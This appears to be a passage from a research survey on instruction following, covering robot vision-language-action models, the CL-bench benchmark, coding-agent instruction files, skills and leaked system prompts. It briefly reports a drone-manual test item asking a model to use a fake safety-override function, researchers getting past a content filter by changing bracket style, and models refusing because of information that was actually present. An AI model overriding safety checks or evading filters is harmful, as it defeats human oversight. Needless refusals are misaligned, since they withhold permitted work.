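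The function vectors may also have differed for reasons largely unrelated to instructions. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction) when one was extracted from demonstrations with open-ended questions and the other from demonstrations with multiple-choice questions. Function vectors therefore encode a good deal about format as well as the task. An instruction and a list of demonstrations also differ in format, so one would expect some difference between their vectors.

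Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever the task was the same, whatever the format. They call the sums of these heads' outputs concept vectors. These heads were almost entirely different from those with the largest effect on the answer. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the two top-20 lists had no heads in common.

In one test, the prompt mixed opposites with French translations, and the researchers tried to steer the model towards the opposite of "salty". A function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. One from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, which is part of that format. Concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But they usually had smaller effects than well-matched function vectors, and almost none on prompts without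 demonstrations. Models seem to represent the task in a general way but to produce their answers mainly by other means. The vectors all came from prompts with demonstrations, so whether instructions activate the same concept vectors remains untested.

### Representations that come and go

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that even when the prompt contains demonstrations, the model has no single, lasting representation of the task. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using a simpler technique than function vectors. They copied a model's entire activity in one layer at one token and pasted it into a prompt without demonstrations.

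Pasting worked well when the activity came from the last token before the answer. Activity from other tokens usually had almost no effect, even though a simple classifier could identify the prompt's task from nearly any of them. The models therefore encoded the task throughout the prompt, but did not form the representation that could make them perform it until just before the answer.

Some tasks did not fit into one token. Gemma became much better at counting the fruits or colours in a short list as it saw more demonstrations, but the pasted activity recovered less than half of that accuracy. When a task combined different steps, such as finding an opposite and then naming a capital, the pasted activity usually supported only the first. The models seemed to form the representation of each later step just before reaching it and to spread it over several tokens.

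These results limit what function vectors can show. The method uses one position in the prompt and represents the task as a fixed sum of outputs, which works for capitals and opposites but less well for counting or for tasks with several parts. Most real instructions describe tasks with several parts. Instructions and demonstrations could share a representation that is spread over tokens and layers where none of these methods would find it.

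## Robots told to do tasks they were not trained on

When a language model gets a text task wrong, it is often hard to tell whether it misread the instruction or lacked the skill. A robot's mistakes are easier to interpret. If someone asks for a toy octopus and the robot reaches for it but drops it, the robot understood the request but lacked the skill. If it neatly picks up a toy car instead, it misunderstood the request despite having the skill.

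### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model. To build one, developers take a model trained on images and text and fine-tune it on recordings of robots, which people usually operate by remote control. Each recording contains camera images, the robot's joint positions and movements, and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares the arrival of Google's RT-2, an early model of this kind from July 2023, to that of GPT-3.

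Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model from the company Physical Intelligence. It combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million, which reads the larger network's internal activity and generates movements. Training such a model normally means raising

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $o$ the recent images and joint positions, and $a$ the movements over the next few moments. This is the objective that Weller and colleagues used for learning from task descriptions, with movements in place of text. The web can teach the model what an octopus looks like, but it has very little to teach about how far to close a gripper around one.

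### Why a robot may ignore its instructions

A recording may contain hundreds of images but only one instruction, and the images often give the instruction away. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, express the problem in terms of uncertainty, $H$. For an image $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and a movement $a$,

$$H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) \le H(\ell\mid v).$$

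The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the movement. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is to someone who has seen the image. If the right side is close to zero, a model can ignore the instruction and do almost as well in training. Text models can also ignore the instruction when their inputs reveal the task.

Xu and colleagues report results for π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The model succeeded 96.9% of the time on the tasks in its training data. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, it succeeded at most 1% of the time in each of four groups of tasks.

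APT first trains the action expert on images and movements alone, then adds instructions. The action expert can already produce movements when the instructions are added, so it can improve further mainly by using them. On the altered instructions, the best version succeeded between 12% and 62% of the time, depending on the group.

### New descriptions for a familiar movement

In *GR-3 Technical Report*, Cheang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a ByteDance model trained on 35,000 recordings of a robot moving 101 objects. All the instructions in these recordings had the form "put A into B". In the test, the robot still had to put an object into a container, but the instructions identified the object in new ways, such as "the animal with tentacles" or "the largest object".

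GR-3 succeeded on 77.1% of these instructions, compared with 40% for π0, an older Physical Intelligence model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same recordings. On 45 objects that were not in the recordings, GR-3 scored 57.8% and π0 scored 40%.

GR-3's lead came from the image captions, questions about images and similar material it was trained on alongside the robot recordings. A version trained without this material did about as well as the full GR-3 on familiar objects, but worse than π0 on the new instructions and new objects. The material contained no robot movements, so it must have helped mainly by teaching the model which object the words referred to.

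New objects were harder than new descriptions, probably because an unfamiliar shape may need a different grip. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that GR-3 struggles to grasp such shapes. They then recorded people's hands moving the 45 objects, up to ten times each, for about half an hour in total. Training on these recordings raised the success rate from 57.8% to 86.7%. The recordings had written labels, so the model may have learned some names as well as grips.

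The same study also tested clearing a table. Some instructions were to put an object in an unusual place, such as a fork in the rubbish bin. π0 tended to put objects into the containers they had gone into during training. Over six kinds of instruction, GR-3 completed 97.5% of the steps and π0 completed 53.8%. GR-3 had also been trained to flag impossible instructions as invalid, such as moving a knife when there was no knife. Flagging them required using the instruction as well as the images, and GR-3 followed instructions less well without this training.

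### Two tasks in one sentence

Xu and colleagues also compared π0.5 and APT on a real robot arm after fine-tuning both on 30 demonstrations of each task. When asked to put a familiar object on a plate, π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts and APT in 29. With new objects, π0.5 succeeded in 11 of 20 and APT in 17.

The simulation tests measured whether the robot understood the instruction separately from whether it completed the task. With new objects in new surroundings, π0.5 went for the right object 62% of the time and completed the task 50% of the time. APT went for the right object 82% of the time but completed the task only about 60% of the time, so its 20-point lead in choosing the right object shrank to about 10 points in completing the task.

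In one task, the robot put items in a storage box and closed it. In another, it put an object on a plate. APT and π0.5 both did well when the instructions came one at a time, even with new verbs and nouns or with the objects swapped between the tasks. When a single prompt combined the two tasks, APT completed both in 13 of 20 trials, while π0.5 did so in none of its 20.

π0.5 had completed the storage task in 16 of 20 attempts and the plate task in 27 of 30. If success on the two tasks were independent, it should have completed both in about 14 of 20 attempts, so lack of skill can't explain why it failed all 20. The researchers attributed the failures to language. In 12, the robot did the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time, and in 8 it chose the wrong object or destination. It often put everything into the box, including the object meant for the plate.

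One way to get a robot to do a task it was not trained on is to have another model split the request into simpler commands. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro turns a request to clear a table into eight short commands, each pairing a skill with an object. This works only if the robot already has each skill and can apply it to the object named.

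### The right object with the wrong movement

Tsagkas and colleagues tested whether robots can apply a skill learned with one object to another. In one of four scenarios, they trained models to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres, using 16 demonstrations of each task. They then instructed the models to rotate the banana. Each attempt earned one point for touching the right object, one for making the right movement and one for completing the task.

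| Model | Score on trained pairs | Score on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |

OTTER and π0.5 scored about 33% on the swapped pairs, which is the score for touching the right object and doing nothing else correctly. They usually found the banana but then moved it back, as they had in training, so they did not follow the verb in the instruction even when they used the noun.

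In the demonstrations, the object always determined the movement, so the models could learn to choose a movement from the object alone. The researchers' model, w²VLA, avoids this problem by handling the object's location and the skill in separate steps. During training, they also hid the detailed image features half the time so that the model could not rely on an object's appearance to choose a movement. When they did not hide these features, its score on swapped pairs in one scenario fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

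w²VLA also made the requested movement every time with objects it had never handled, such as a soda can. Its failures came from differences in shape, since a movement that works for a bottle may not work for a mug. The experiment is small, with six trials for each pair, but it shows that a robot can understand half an instruction, which an overall success rate would hide.

### New movements

Results are worse when the movement itself is new. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded about 24% of the time on unseen simulated tasks. It could turn off a light and close a microwave, but it failed to turn on an oven or close a laptop. Task difficulty explains some of the failures, since π0.5 also scored 0% on two tasks it was trained on, placing cups on a holder and fitting a ring onto a peg.

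*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) reports that a model trained on 45 simulated tasks almost always failed at some of five others, including hitting a block with a hammer. The instruction alone was not enough to produce the hitting movement, but the model learned it once its training data included videos of robots doing the unseen tasks, even though the videos came with no record of the motor commands.

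Sometimes a person can break a new task into movements the robot already knows. Ai and colleagues did this with π0.7 by talking it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, step by step. They could then use the record of this coaching to train a second model to give the steps. The task is a new combination of trained parts, much like those in the experiments with invented languages. Coaching will be less useful where the movements are hard to put into words. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) makes this point about coordinating two arms.

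Robots therefore handle new wordings, new objects and new ways of referring to an object better than new movements, as long as the model uses language at all. This is probably because pretraining covers objects and words far more thoroughly than movements. But a new object can also require a partly new movement, such as gripping an unfamiliar shape.

### Showing a video instead

A sentence leaves out most of what a movement involves. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) points out that "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or how the labels should face. A video can show the order of the steps, what the scene should look like after each one, and the final arrangement.

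In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of instruction using a world action model, which predicts a video of what should happen next and then computes the movements that would produce it. They trained the model on 43 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and tested it on seven others, with 300 attempts at each. The test tasks included opening a microwave, putting bread in a basket and stacking three blocks.

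| Model | Form of instruction | Average success on seven unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WAN-Action, no robot pretraining | Language | 11.0% |
| Zero-WAM, no robot pretraining | Human video | 36.4% |
| LingBot-VA, with robot pretraining | Language | 17.5% |
| Zero-WAM, text-only version | Language | 39.4% |
| Zero-WAM | Human video | 47.0% |

In the main comparison, Zero-WAM outscores LingBot-VA by 29.5 points with a video and by 22 points with only text. The 22 points come mainly from Zero-WAM's pretraining data, which the researchers balanced so that a few heavily repeated tasks would not dominate. The advantage of video over text is therefore 7.5 points. Without robot pretraining it is about 25 points, so video seems to help most when the model has had little robot pretraining.

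A model can ignore a video, as it can a sentence, and extrapolate from what the robot has just done. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues trained Zero-WAM to predict several later moments as well as the next one. Without this extra training, Zero-WAM's success rate with videos was only 28.6%, lower than the text-only version's.

The test videos were also unusually informative. The researchers used AI models to generate them from recordings of a robot doing the same tasks, so each video showed human hands following a solution that had worked for a robot. A video filmed at home might show movements that don't suit the robot's body as well.

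Tests on a real robot compared Zero-WAM, which was given videos, with LingBot-VA, which was given detailed text. The tests used new objects, orders and positions within familiar kinds of task, with 30 trials of each kind. Zero-WAM succeeded more often at putting objects into containers (16 times to 13), moving three objects in the right order (10 to 3) and inserting two table legs into the right holes (5 to 0). Because the models differ in more than the form of instruction, these results are only weak evidence that video instructions work better than text.

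A picture can help even when the user supplies only a sentence. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, so Ai and colleagues have an image model generate a picture of how the scene should look a moment later. The image model can work out everything in the picture from the instruction and the robot's cameras. The picture helps because the robot model no longer has to work out all of this itself, just as the description of the inputs helped Huang and Ge's small transformers. Some newer systems instead rely on a demonstration. Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Rewolucja w robotyce?* that Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 attempts a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights.

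### Plausible videos that a robot cannot follow

When a world action model fails at a new task, it may have predicted the wrong video or derived the wrong movements from that video. Zhao, Ye and colleagues separated these two causes in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026). They trained a network on 9,637 hours of robot data to infer the movement between any two images. They then kept this network fixed and changed only the source of the images.

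| Source of the movements | Success on unseen LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|
| Original recorded movements, replayed | 72.3% |
| Inferred from recorded images | 57.0% |
| Inferred from images predicted by Cosmos | 0.4% |
| Inferred from images predicted by WAN2.2 | 0.3% |

The network could infer usable movements on unseen tasks, so the predicted images were mostly at fault. The two video models reproduced the background well but drew grippers that looked flat or had impossible fingers. A viewer might still recognise the task in such a video, but a robot needs the gripper's position to be accurate where it touches the object.

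The researchers then added a penalty for errors that affect movement. Let $f(o, o')$ be the movement that the fixed network infers from a current image $o$ and a later image $o'$. If $\hat o'$ is the predicted later image and $a$ is the movement the robot actually made, the penalty is roughly

$$\|f(o,\hat o') - f(o,o')\|^2 + \|f(o,\hat o') - a\|^2.$$

It penalises a small error in the gripper more than a large error in the wallpaper. With it, success rose to 51.7% for Cosmos and 47.0% for WAN2.2, close to the 57.0% achieved with recorded images. The training data still contained none of the test tasks, so the models had been able to generalise much further than their first results suggested. Because the same network trained and tested the video models, some of the gain may be specific to that network.

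Some world action models scored higher than these near-zero results. WAN-Action, which Zhou and colleagues built from WAN2.2, scored 11% on its unseen tasks, and Zero-WAM scored far higher after pretraining on robot data.

### Few tasks, many trials

Researchers can run hundreds of trials in simulation, but this doesn't make up for testing only a few tasks. Zero-WAM's results on the seven tasks ranged from 9% for stacking blocks to 85% for placing a cup. Its average would be 41% without the cup task and 53% without the block task, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would do on an eighth task.

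It is also unclear how new the seven tasks were. Zero-WAM's pretraining data covered more than 6,000 action-object combinations, some of which were probably similar to placing a cup or opening a microwave.

Simulated objects can themselves cause failures. Tsagkas and colleagues found that the "cream cheese" in LIBERO is a plain blue box, so a model that has learned to recognise cream cheese can't find it, while a model that has memorised the scene can. Testing with real objects avoids this problem but is slow, and most of the real-robot results above come from 10 to 40 attempts per condition.

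### General-purpose models in control

Some recent tests put a general-purpose model in control of a robot without robot-specific fine-tuning by the user. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. The results were very good after five iterations.

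*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small comparison that the data company Toloka ran on a two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, the model Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the movements directly from what it saw, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra could only choose ready-made movements from their written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. Direct control cost about $5 per attempt and required adjustments for the model's slow responses.

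## Unfamiliar rule books and written guidance in real work

Most of the robots' instructions were a sentence long. Workers also have to follow manuals, regulations and internal rules that run to thousands of words, and companies now give language models such documents. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built the benchmark CL-bench to test whether models can use documents whose contents are new to them.

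### Rule books written for the test

Experts wrote 500 documents, called contexts, including the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, new programming languages and product manuals. They kept the material unfamiliar by inventing it, altering real facts and definitions, or taking it from obscure or very recent sources. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. There are 1,899 tasks, and about half depend on the answers to earlier tasks. The average input is 10,400 tokens long, and the longest is 65,000.

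The experts also wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, or rubrics, for grading the answers. GPT-5.1 checked each answer against the rubrics for its task, and the answer counted only if it passed all of them.

This is a strict standard, because a task has 16.6 rubrics on average. If a model met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about $0.9^{16.6}$, or 17%, of tasks with that many rubrics. To solve 90% of them, it would have to meet each requirement 99.4% of the time. A model with a low score may therefore have learned a good deal from the context.

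A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the contexts, so the answers depended on the documents, but this does not prove that everything in the documents was new. For example, one rubric requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* "as stated in Source 1". Film budgets are often public, but a model can't identify which figure Source 1 gives without access to it.

### A drone manual

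One context is a manual for software that controls delivery drones at a fictional company, SkyNet Logistics. The model has to turn an operator's requests into program-like steps and explain them. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only functions from the manual.

In one task, the operator wants drone D-998 to rush hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that doesn't exist. The model should refuse to use it and then set out all the steps of the delivery, including a call to `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the manual requires.

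Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly, but its alternative left out the airspace request and never filled in the drone's number or destination. It passed two of the four rubrics, so it got no credit.

The omitted airspace rule was in the manual, but the omitted drone number and destination were in the operator's request, so leaving out those two details was not a failure to learn anything new.

Most experiments with invented tasks put the one relevant rule next to the input. Here, the model had to work out which of many rules applied to a request that didn't mention airspace, which is much closer to how people use a manual.

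### Stated rules and laws hidden in data

Dou and colleagues tested ten models with reasoning on. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, ranging from 13.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 23.7% for GPT-5.1.

| Category | Average input length (tokens) | Tasks solved, average of ten models | Tasks solved, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as fictional laws | 8,300 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
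| Rule systems, such as new games or programming languages | 12,200 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedures, such as product manuals | 8,500 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Discovery and simulation | 16,700 | 11.8% | 18.1% |

In the discovery and simulation category, the model often has to find a law in data, such as measurements of electrons moving through a magnetic field. In the other categories, the context contains the knowledge, rules or procedure in words. This difference resembles the one between examples and instructions. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring rules is harder for models than applying them.

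More detailed results fit this conclusion less well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, its highest average in any category, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models solved fewer than 11% of the tasks set in simulated environments. Those environments can come with stated rules, so a model that fails there has not necessarily failed to infer a law.

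Models also had trouble with some stated rules. Most solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems, while every model solved more than 29% of those on regulations. Even within law, Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points higher on applying regulations than on giving legal advice, which requires weighing evidence and identifying the parties involved.

The discovery tasks also had the longest inputs, and longer inputs generally lowered scores. They were the smallest group, with 199 tasks, and their results varied more from run to run. CL-bench uses different problems in each category, whereas a clean comparison would present the same rule once in words and once as data.

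### Why the answers failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and many had more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misapplied them in 61.5% and broke a format requirement in 35.3%. For Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, the figures were 66.3%, 63.0% and 45.8%. Failures by stronger models tended to involve ignored context less often than failures by weaker models, but misapplied context about as often. A few failures were refusals, typically on the grounds that information was missing, although the context contained it.

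These labels don't identify the cause of an error. If the airspace request is missing, the model may have misread the manual, lost track of the rule in a long text, reasoned badly about whether it applied, or failed to follow it.

Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The drop could come from trouble recalling long documents, but longer rule books usually also have more rules and exceptions. Increasing GPT-5.1's reasoning effort raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 got worse on several kinds of task. Some contexts also contradict what models learned in training, so some failures may come from models falling back on that training, as they do when instructed to give wrong answers.

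Giving the model only the relevant passages would help separate finding a rule from applying it, as Chen Zhang and colleagues did with the grammar of Zhuang.

Results from another benchmark, China's SuperCLUE, hint that handling long text and following precise instructions are separate abilities. Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.86 on very long contexts but only 50.00 on precise instruction following, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Both scores were the highest of any Chinese model. However, the instruction test may just be harder.

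### Later scores and other judges

All ten models are now old. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists a score of 20.5% for a later model, MiniMax M3. The best result cited in *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), from October, is 28.1%. GPT-5.1 achieved it with a method that turns the context into a specification, then checks the answer against it and repairs any faults. The method also uses demonstrations in the style of the rubrics, so part of the gain over 23.7% may come from anticipating how the grader works.

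Neither figure covers the strongest models of late 2026, so they do not show that current models still fail most of these tasks. High scores from new models could also be misleading, since the tasks are public and could be in their training data.

Scores also depend on the judge. Dou and colleagues found that two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's grading more than 90% of the time. If that figure refers to whole tasks, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that failed every answer would agree with GPT-5.1 about 83% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and five models scored between 1.7% and 6.6% without any added method. The researchers suspect GPT-5.4 grades more strictly.

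Even repeating the official grading can be difficult. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that OpenAI's content filter blocked many requests that used the official judging prompt. The researchers avoided the filter by changing the prompt's bracket style, but could not guarantee that the scores would stay the same.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

CL-bench's contexts are designed to contain what the model needs, but ordinary workplace guidance may leave some of it out. Coding agents read, edit and test the files in a software project. Many projects include a file for these agents, often called AGENTS.md, that describes the project and lists the tools and conventions to use. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

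*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The tasks were 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had provided such a file, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had none. Four agents, running on models that are now old, attempted the tasks with and without a file.

| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Change in tasks solved | p-value | Average change in cost |
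|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | A language model | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Lesser-known projects | A language model | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Lesser-known projects | The developers | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of the three changes in success is statistically significant, but the study may have been too small to detect a useful effect from the developers' files. A p-value of 0.21 implies a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the true effect could range from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points.

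The developers' files did better than those written by models, with a p-value of 0.038. This is weak evidence, because the researchers made four such comparisons and one could easily produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. The paper gives 19% as the largest cost increase from developers' files, but by its own figures 19% is the average. For GPT-5.2, the cost rose by 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

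Project overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. An agent can list the folders itself, so an overview adds little. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt.

The study counted a task as solved if the new code passed the task's tests. This measure could miss the main benefit of an instruction file, since code can follow a project's conventions better without passing any more tests. The researchers also had a language model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which may have left less for the file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that Python is common in training data, so instruction files may be more useful for rarer languages. They recommend including only requirements that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

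### Skills

Skills are packages of guidance that an agent can open when it needs them for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a financial report. They can include scripts and templates as well as instructions. *SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much skills help by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without them, three times each. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

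*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) defines the usefulness of a skill as

$$\Delta = P_{\text{skill}} - P_{\text{no skill}},$$

where $P$ is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. If $\Delta$ is negative, the skill did harm.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports SkillsBench results for 86 tasks in 11 fields, including healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Curated skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.7% with skills, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without them, though both models are now old.

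This gain is much larger than any from the coding files, probably because the skills supplied specialist procedures that the models didn't know. The coding files mostly accompanied code that the agents could inspect. The SkillsBench skills also came with the tasks, so they were sure to be relevant. Some of the gain may come from ready-made scripts that do part of the work, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the written instructions.

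In everyday use, an agent may have to choose the right skill from a large library. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) therefore tests each agent without skills, with skills that a person has picked for the task, and with a library from which the agent's software has to choose. Comparing the first two conditions measures the value of the guidance, and comparing the last two measures how much of that value is lost when the agent has to find the guidance itself.

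The prompts never name a skill, and each skill has to work for a whole class of problems, so it can't just contain the answer to one test. The researchers don't publish the text of the skills because several belong to collaborators, so outsiders can't check which kinds of instruction made the difference.

### What system prompts contain

Developers give an assistant its standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 of these prompts from 62 companies. Most were leaked or reconstructed, so they may be incomplete or altered.

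The prompts for chat assistants average 5,630 words, and those for coding agents average 3,878. Five Claude models have both a prompt published by Anthropic and a leaked one. The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with most of the extra text covering tools. A model with one of the longest prompts therefore receives a rule book longer than the typical CL-bench context before it sees the user's request.

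A simple program that sorted the text by purpose assigned about 58% of the words to tools and how to use them, 12% to formatting and style, and 5% to safety. These shares are rough, since the program sorted only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs correctly. Among lines with words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concern tools and 56 concern harmful content. Much of this material is information that a model can't get from pretraining, such as which tools a particular product has and how to call them.

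Many prompts also contain instructions that could conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 call for both brevity and thoroughness, 116 both forbid lists and require lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 include instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions don't contradict each other if they apply to different situations, as they may, but the model then has to work out which one applies.

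Guidance can also go out of date. One Anthropic prompt of 34,900 words contains 922 web addresses, dates, version numbers and similar details that could become wrong. Most are repeats, and its 753 mentions of models refer to only 15 different ones. A line about a discontinued model or a renamed tool is worse than no line if the model reading it relies on it. Nguyen and colleagues' theory suggests that adding detail to such guidance helps little unless the model can check whether it still applies.

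Each new rule can help with the cases it covers, but it also gives the model one more instruction to keep track of and reconcile with the rest. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the text of the prompts, so they could not measure how often conflicting or outdated lines cause mistakes. Developers could measure this by removing a passage and rerunning the same tasks, as the skill benchmarks do. They would have to check whether the agent meets the passage's requirements as well as whether it completes the tasks, since a style rule may work perfectly without increasing the number of tasks completed.
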